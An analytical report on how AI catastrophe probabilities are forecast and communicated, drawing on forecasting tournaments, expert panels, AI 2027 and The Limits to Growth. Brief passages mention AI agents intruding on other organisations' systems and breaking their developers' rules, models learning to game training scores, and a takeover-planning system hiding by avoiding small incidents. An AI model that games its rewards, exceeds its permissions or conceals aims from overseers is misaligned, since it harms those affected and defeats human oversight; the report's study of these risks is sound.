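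Some methods also get part of their value from growing hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10 percent in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that credits the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm will overestimate how fast it could progress with a fixed number of chips. Davidson suspects that the error is small in practice, because companies probably compare models trained only months apart, and computing power doesn't grow very much in that time. He suggests that companies check by training with this year's algorithms on last year's amount of computing power and publishing how much of the improvement remains. If nearly all of it remains, the gains from new methods depend little on larger training runs.

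## Expert judgement about systems that do not yet exist

Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires someone to judge how likely a future system is to escape control, because measurements of AI progress and experiments on today's models are not enough. Forecasters have mostly asked people to put a number on that likelihood. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) offered scenarios without such an estimate. It described a sudden decline as the most probable result of unchanged growth, but didn't say how likely growth was to continue unchanged.

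Resource forecasters could leave probabilities out because readers could examine and dispute each step from cause to harm in their model. AI forecasters have no widely accepted model of a takeover. Unlike a scenario, a probability also lets people compare AI with nuclear war or a pandemic and decide how much to spend on each.

This number is usually called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford gives the example of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machines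 would supply it. P(doom) can mislead in the same way, because a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control call for different precautions, and nobody can choose between them from a single figure that covers both.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The participants estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds.

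According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent for the experts and 2.13 percent for the superforecasters. Answers varied widely within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

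These forecasts can't be scored until 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. That would support the low estimates if people who are better at predicting others' opinions are also better at predicting the future. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them may just have known how their friends think.

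In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy to a similar degree, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The wording of the two questions differed slightly, but the experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and still six times with it. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what happens after AGI arrives.

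Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this result a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI tests, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. Across all the questions covered, the two groups were about equally accurate,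 and individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

The institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. The AI results are still a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did, but a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' view of the danger. The superforecasters estimated that even if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070, the risk of extinction would rise only to about 1 percent.

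### Surveys and panels since then

The largest poll of AI researchers, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Headlines claimed that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, and small changes in wording can have enormous effects. In related research by the tournament's organisers, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

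The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, which it surveys monthly (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute says the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates as 0.3 percent by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

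The panel also gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median for 2100 was 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. These conditional forecasts are closer than a single figure to the method of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and more useful because readers can apply their own view of how fast AI will progress.

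People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people due to attend a February 2026 meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Few people would attend such a meeting if they thought the risk was negligible, and one commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook.

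| Respondents | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity in five years | 2.13% |
| 30 AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity in five years | 12% |
| Panel of experts, 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity in five years | 5% |
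| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

The 12 and 5 percent figures come from different people, so the fall does not show that experts have become calmer. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts, compared with 9 percent of its superforecasters, had attended meetings of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously. The 25 percent figure also covers a broader outcome than extinction, since it includes permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

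The definition of catastrophe can matter even more than the choice of experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a study from late 2025 in which 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes as several rounds of anonymous ratings, with a chance to read other people's reasons between rounds. Assuming no further precautions, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was above 10 percent for 18 of the risks. The panel's estimate was 0.3 percent, but it was for the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. The Delphi study counted a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic.

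The standing panel's answers on smaller disasters are much closer to the Delphi study's. The panel's experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and its superforecasters gave 70 percent. The two groups nearly agree on this, although their counterparts in 2022 were far apart on extinction. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Combined with their 62 percent, that implies a chance of about 15 percent by 2031.

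The institute now also asks AI models for forecasts. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark in July, but that benchmark uses questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, and models get no more feedback than people do on questions about 2050.

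### How the forecasts have moved

The panel's dates for advanced AI are late by the standards of the industry. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did, the median date was 2050. The definition required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Because the experts were predicting the panel's agreement, their answers are not ordinary probabilities that AGI will exist. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected because it presented answers to a similar question, in which people predicted other people's judgements, as ordinary probabilities.

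The same survey shows how quickly AI progress can catch up with a forecast. The panel's experts expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, but its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) moved them sharply earlier. The update's contributors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. According to a commenter on the safety leaders' survey, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had in January put only about a 10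 percent chance on superintelligence by 2027.

Although the two milestones aren't identical, the size of the change is still informative. Going from 10 percent to 35 percent multiplies the odds by almost five, and going to 65 percent multiplies them by about seventeen. To justify the smaller change, the year's evidence would have to be almost five times as likely in a world where such AI is about to arrive as in one where it isn't. The project's main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR's own estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was very uncertain. A real, lasting acceleration might justify a change of that size, but a temporary one like those that new methods have produced before would not.

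In the same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's account of the Hinton Lectures. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. His warning was more definite than in September, when Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

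Christiano knows this kind of training better than almost anyone, so his judgement deserves more weight than a typical survey response, but it is still one person's judgement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but researchers could favour that whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

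### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. They say a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past frequencies, a well-tested theory or personal judgement.

Past frequencies are useful only with a suitable reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that human extinction from AI has none. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps to predict whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and can use theory to calculate how much dust it would take to ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how institutions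 behave, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

A good record would be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1 percent. Both are graded with a standard score based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only one question in a hundred and lowers the expected score very little on each. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million questions to show that the other forecaster was better.

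That calculation proves less than they claim, because it gives the two forecasters different questions, and luck in the questions then hides most of the difference. If *ε* is the floor, the cautious forecaster loses an average of about *ε*/4 on each question whose true probability is below *ε*. When both answer the same questions, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the difference falls to roughly

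11/*ε*²,

or about 110,000 for a floor of 1 percent. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,100 are enough. Gross exaggeration is easier still to detect. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events, none of which happens, is probably estimating too high, since at least one should have happened with 95 percent probability.

Researchers could therefore test how well people forecast rare events, at some expense. But the tests would cover events like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and the results would be evidence about forecasts of AI extinction only if the same skill applied to them. The essay has to rely mostly on its argument about reference classes, which is its stronger part.

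Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a higher figure. Estimates could also be too low, because people who sell AI or enjoy working on it have reasons to think it safe.

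Defenders of the numbers reply that everyone who argues about policy is already forecasting, and that words such as "negligible" or "high" only hide the forecast. Christiano's "high risk" could mean 20 percent to one listener and 80 percent to another. Numbers also expose inconsistencies. Suppose someone puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI cyberattack that shuts down the national grid at 1 percent. That person can't consistently say that such an attack would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand, because 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in a hundred thousand, already ten times the original estimate.

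A reader of the essay also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but a company also imposes on people when it exposes everyone to a possible catastrophe without asking them. The argument is then about who must prove what, and better forecasts won't settle it.

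Another reader pointed out that AI forecasts lack an obvious baseline, which is less of a problem for resource forecasts. For an asteroid, scientists can estimate the risk if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. World3's standard run provides a similar baseline for growth. But AI companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of business, so a forecast that assumes no safety work describes a world that nobody expects. When one forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, they may be assuming different amounts of safety work.

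The tournament paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society come largely from different views of history and technological change, which technical expertise doesn't settle. It cites Hinton's remark that optimists and pessimists differ in mood, and that he is "mildly depressed". If this is right, averaging more experts will make the estimate steadier without adding much information. The forecasts can still guide some decisions, because if a precaution is worth taking at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, nobody has to decide between them and the experts.

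### MIRI's reading of *The Limits to Growth*

Forecasters who have no obvious reference class often look for single historical cases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried this in 2013, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, hired the researcher Jonah Sinick to find out how well people had planned for distant events in the past. Muehlhauser wanted to answer people who doubted that anyone could know what to do about AI several decades in advance, and he promised to publish his emails with Sinick.

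The exchange in *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013) began on June 15, when Muehlhauser suggested examining *The Limits to Growth* (1972). He wrote that people often described the book as a failed doomsday prophecy, but that he knew some academics thought its failures were overblown. He wanted to know whether its projections had been roughly right, whether anyone had carried out its recommendations, and what the effects had been.

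Two days later Sinick dismissed the book based on what he called superficial first impressions. The team seemed to have no record of good work, and it seemed to have assumed in its model that people couldn't substitute one resource for another. On June 22 he added that the four authors had been about 31 or younger and that two of them hadn't finished their doctorates, so the project was likely to fail from the start. He considered the investigation complete, and he counted it against MIRI that its staff were similarly young and inexperienced.

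Muehlhauser asked whether the book had actually been wrong, and whether its authors had overlooked substitution or had reasons to think it wouldn't matter. He wrote that without knowing this, he and Sinick could only guess how age and prestige affect forecasting. Sinick looked at a synopsis of the book's thirty-year update, found its evidence weak and dropped the subject.

On July 7 he reported that he had read most of the book and that his impression was now "very different". The book had discussed substitution at length after all, qualified its claims and presented its scenarios as something like thought experiments. MIRI concluded that the book met high standards and made no significant predictions that had turned out to be wrong.

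This second verdict was probably too generous, since the book's main forecast was still untested in 2013 and some of its wording was much less guarded. His first verdict was worse, because he had judged the book by its reputation and by a reference class of young, unproven teams. That reference class would have been a reasonable starting point if he could not have read the book. Anyone who cites the failure of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as evidence about AI forecasts should at least check which prediction failed.

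Sinick's other cases suggest that predictions can be partly right in misleading ways. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius correctly worked out how carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to do good. Someone today could likewise be right about the growth of AI capability but wrong about its effects. In 1975 an official American study of nuclear safety estimated one accident that damaged a reactor's core per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident came after about 500 years of operation. If the estimate had been right, the chance of an accident that soon would have been about 2.5 percent. Sinick noted that this may have been bad luck, and that the study hadn't covered that type of reactor. Still, the case suggests how an estimate can be wrong even when engineers have a detailed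 theory and real components to test.

### Six features for comparing cases

MIRI also asked how well governments would handle the invention of AGI. In MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick list six features that a historical case should largely share with advanced AI before anyone draws lessons from it:

1. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time.
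2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

MIRI set climate change aside as too different from AI. Its harms would fall mainly on poor people in poor countries, so policymakers had much less personal reason to act. The expected damage also seemed far smaller than that from AI, and human extinction seemed very unlikely. MIRI found the 2008 financial crisis more informative. Many powerful people ignored warnings about excessive borrowing even though the crisis would hurt them, and MIRI took this as a small reason to worry about AI. All these findings were preliminary.

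A serious objection to the decision about climate change is that MIRI measured other cases against its own view of how dangerous AI is, which its critics dispute. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent would find climate change a much closer match. A difference in size also matters only if the lesson depends on it. Climate negotiations could still show how countries behave when each gains by leaving the others to cut emissions, and companies racing to build AI face a similar temptation.

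MIRI didn't score resource depletion on the six features, so the ratings below are this report's own. There are separate ratings for a shortage of one metal and for the pollution collapse that World3 produces when it starts with twice the resources.

| Feature | Shortage of one metal | Pollution collapse in World3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable timing | Partly: reserves mislead, but prices usually give notice | Yes: the date depends on delays and unknown limits |
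| Little experience | No: many shortages have come and gone | Partly: local damage is familiar, global collapse is not |
| Difficult cooperation | No: buyers respond separately to the price | Yes: each country gains from its own industry |
| Work needed in advance | Partly: new mines take years | Yes: damage continues after emissions stop |
| Personal reasons to act | Partly: shortages anger voters | Weak: much of the harm comes after leaders retire |
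| Global stakes | No | Yes |

A metal shortage has almost nothing in common with the AI case, so the successes of markets against shortages are little evidence of how governments will handle AI. The pollution collapse has four of the features clearly and one in part. It differs most on personal incentives, where MIRI assumed that leaders would fear for their own lives. That assumption fits a sudden takeover, but in gradual disempowerment, ministers and executives benefit from each step as they take it, much as they do from industrial growth. The pollution case may therefore be a closer guide to gradual disempowerment than MIRI's list suggests.

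The features help us judge whether we can learn anything from a case about how people respond to a danger, but a perfect match would not make the danger itself any more likely.

### What "not yet built" means in late 2026

When MIRI made its list, advanced AI was a matter for later decades, and the world had almost no experience with it. The world now has some experience. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) mentions incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. However, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that this year's International AI Safety Report found existing systems unable to cause a loss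 of control.

Only some premises of the takeover forecast have therefore been observed in existing systems. Developers have built agents that carry out long technical tasks, and some of those agents have broken rules that their developers meant them to follow. Nobody has seen a system that keeps an aim of its own for months, or one strong enough to defeat human resistance. It is still disputed whether tests on present agents reveal much about such systems.

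How much this should change someone's estimate depends on which premise they doubted. Suppose again that someone gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, or 41 percent for all of them together. If seeing capable agents made that person certain of the first premise, the total would rise only to 51 percent. Someone who had given the first premise 10 percent and the other three 80 percent each would go from 5 percent to 51 percent. Someone who had always expected capable AI but thought developers would keep it under control might hardly change their estimate.

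Researchers can also count small disasters involving existing agents, much as scientists use small earthquakes to estimate the risk of large ones. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale, so a record of small ones gives a fair idea of how often big ones will come. Harford hopes that smaller losses from AI might similarly reveal something about larger ones. But the Earth's crust changes little from one decade to the next, whereas developers replace their models every few months, and a system planning a takeover would have reason to avoid small incidents. A count of accidents could still show whether the panel's implied 15 percent chance of a serious AI disaster by 2031 was reasonable. It would be a poor basis for estimating the chance of a takeover, which might not resemble a larger version of any accident counted.

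## What warnings do to the people who hear them

A warning can do good or harm whether or not it is right. People who call forecasts of AI catastrophe alarmist often mean both that the forecasts are false and that repeating them frightens people into bad decisions or teaches them to ignore the next warning. Evidence on the second complaint comes from the reception of *The Limits to Growth*, research on weather warnings and surveys about AI.

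### How a table of examples became a list of dates

A table in the second chapter of *The Limits to Growth* shows how many years the known reserves of 19 non-renewable resources would last at constant use and at growing use, and how many years five times those reserves would last at growing use. The figures are 11, 9 and 29 years for gold, and 31, 20 and 50 years for petroleum. Meadows and colleagues meant the table to illustrate exponential growth, and World3 did not use its figures.

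Many readers added the middle figure to 1972 and concluded that gold would run out in 1981 and petroleum in 1992. Environmental groups used these dates to argue for conservation. Later critics, including the journalist Ronald Bailey, used the same dates to argue that the book had failed. Both sides had an obvious reason to choose these numbers. They were easier to quote than an explanation of feedback loops, and they were the only numbers in the book about materials that people could name.

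Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* are right that the book never presented the table as a timetable. But it did little to prevent that reading beyond remarking that real depletion would be more complicated. It also predicted that, if current trends continued, most important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly 100 years from now". Even the table's more generous column would have misled a careful reader, because it had gold running out by 2001 and petroleum by 2022. Reserves grow when companies look for more, so no column in the table could have given a reliable date.

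President Jimmy Carter used similar arithmetic in April 1977, when he told Americans that if demand kept rising by 5 percent a year, the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade. People seem to drop such conditions when they repeat an illustrative number, and critics still quote Carter's warning as a failed prediction, usually without the "if" or the word "proven".

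### Ehrlich's deadlines

Paul Ehrlich attached few conditions to his predictions. *The Population Bomb* (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Pessimists Archive quotes him as saying, around the same time, "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come." The 1970s had terrible famines, but not on that scale.

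In World3's standard run, population doesn't fall until well into the twenty-first century, so the missed deadlines of the 1970s don't count against it. People often lump the forecasts together anyway. Palladium presents *The Limits to Growth* as adding two more mechanisms of doom to Ehrlich's, one of them the exhaustion of materials such as chromium. But *The Limits to Growth* estimated that known chromium reserves alone would last 95 years, until 2067. The confusion is understandable because both books warned about exponential population growth and came out within four years of each other.

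Pessimists Archive also blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and for China's one-child policy. India sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, many of them under pressure. But the country had run a national family planning programme since 1952, and the worst coercion came while the government had suspended civil liberties, so Ehrlich was at most one influence among several.

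The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh found that Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, came across European work in the Club of Rome's tradition on a trip in 1978. He then used similar methods to project China's population a century ahead, and his projections helped persuade leaders to limit families to one child. A more careful forecast than Ehrlich's had helped to justify coercion, even though the average number of children per Chinese woman had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three.

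This history is a reason to examine the remedies proposed with a warning. Pessimists Archive objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike, and argues that even a six-month pause would lead to deaths by delaying new drugs. CSIS expects rules written out of fear to stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. These are real harms. However, governments can end a pause if the fear proves mistaken, whereas nobody could give India's patients back the choice officials took from them.

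### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) risked a similar misreading by putting a year in its title. At the launch, co-author Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an intelligence explosion to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and because "it would be annoying to change".

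AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines the modal year as the most likely single year, and the median as the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent. These can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8 percent chance of happening in 2026, 16 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 7 percent in 2030, with the remaining 45 percent later or never. The modal year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030. Even if these probabilities are all correct, there is an 84 percent chance that the event will not happen in 2027.

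In November 2025, more than seven months after the scenario was published, the team added a note to it "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

Readers had a better excuse for treating *AI 2027* as a prediction than for treating the 1972 table as one. Meadows and colleagues offered their table as an illustration, but the *AI 2027* team said its goal was "predictive accuracy". In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a member of the team, explains that a vague story is more likely to be true, but that a detailed one is worth writing even if it is unlikely, because it gives people something definite to examine.

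The team has at least checked its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, and a later update put it at about 75 percent. At 75 percent, what the scenario describes for the end of 2027 would happen around the end of 2028. That delay would hardly matter to someone deciding how urgently to prepare, though anyone judging only by the dates would call the forecast a failure.

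Forecasters who regularly update their dates can look unreliable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues pushed their dates back in December 2025, then brought them forward again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. In the subtitle, they reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions. Forecasters should do this, but critics can still quote whichever date proves least accurate.

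So far, forecasts of AI capability have more often been too low than too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected too little. Those who had expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were not off by much. If *AI 2027* comes to be seen as a failed prophecy, as *The Limits to Growth* has been, the reason may be that its title names a year.

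### What false alarms do to trust

People may stop listening to warnings after enough false alarms, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since 1970, and by the end of 2020 the dates of 48 had passed. About 43 percent of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. Those that did had a smaller presence online, although scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty more than against science. But the link between mentioning uncertainty and having a smaller online presence is only a correlation, and a celebrity's forecast might spread widely with or without caveats.

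They also note that people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails. This is literally true of human extinction, because survivors would find that every past extinction forecast had failed, whether their ancestors had been safe or lucky. It is not true of famines or melting ice, which leave plenty of people to record that a forecast was right, so failed forecasts of these events do count against the people who made them.

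A failed forecast can also hurt people who never made it. *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* (Gavin, 2025), a post on a blog by climate scientists, discusses predictions from almost two decades ago that Arctic summer sea ice would soon be gone. Most climate scientists never accepted these predictions, which soon proved wrong. But Al Gore had mentioned them, the press had covered them widely, and opponents of climate policy still bring them up.

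It is harder to establish whether this changes what people do. The best data come from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for factors such as each tornado's strength and how early the warning came. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and tornadoes that came without a warning lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less willing to respond to the next warning.

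Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken shelter or other precautions. Nor did it predict what the person thought the rate was, and people generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. The study relied on people's memories. Variation in the rate was also limited, since the county average was about 87 percent and nearly a third of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Simmons and Sutter avoided the memory problem by counting deaths, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways they could not measure.

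LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had laboratory participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more likely to follow the advice.

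In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, Su, Burgeno and Joslyn asked 349 students to decide whether schools should close for snow. On a six-point scale, trust in a forecaster averaged 3.51 after an accurate forecast and 2.40 after an inaccurate one. When two forecasters disagreed, trust did not fall significantly, and the students tended to become more cautious. If people react to AI forecasts the same way, public disagreement among experts may damage trust less than a confident forecast whose date passes without incident.

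The scoring in that experiment also shows why sensible warnings are often false alarms. Closing the schools cost 2 points, and leaving them open in heavy snow cost 6, so it paid to close them whenever the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. Someone who closed at 35 percent would be right to do so and would usually see less snow than expected. In general, if a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds

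*C* / *L*

When the loss from a disaster would be a hundred times the cost of acting on a warning, people should act once the probability is just over 1 percent. About 99 of every 100 warnings issued at that probability will be false, so a long list of false alarms is weak evidence that the people who raised them were foolish. False alarms may still make others less willing to listen. The paper *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that this happens most when people take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction.

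All these experiments and surveys concern hazards that recur. People in Alabama see real tornadoes as well as false alarms, so they can learn that tornado warnings are worth obeying even when 75 percent of them are false. Nobody can learn this about warnings of human extinction, because nobody would survive the event. Trust in the people who give those warnings will have to depend on their nearer-term predictions, such as how fast AI will improve and how often it will break rules.

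### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

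The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

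This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about editors, legislators and charities, who have a fixed number of pages, hours or dollars to allocate. Critics of extinction talk often have these groups in mind. The participants also answered right after reading a few headlines, so their answers can't show what years of coverage might do.

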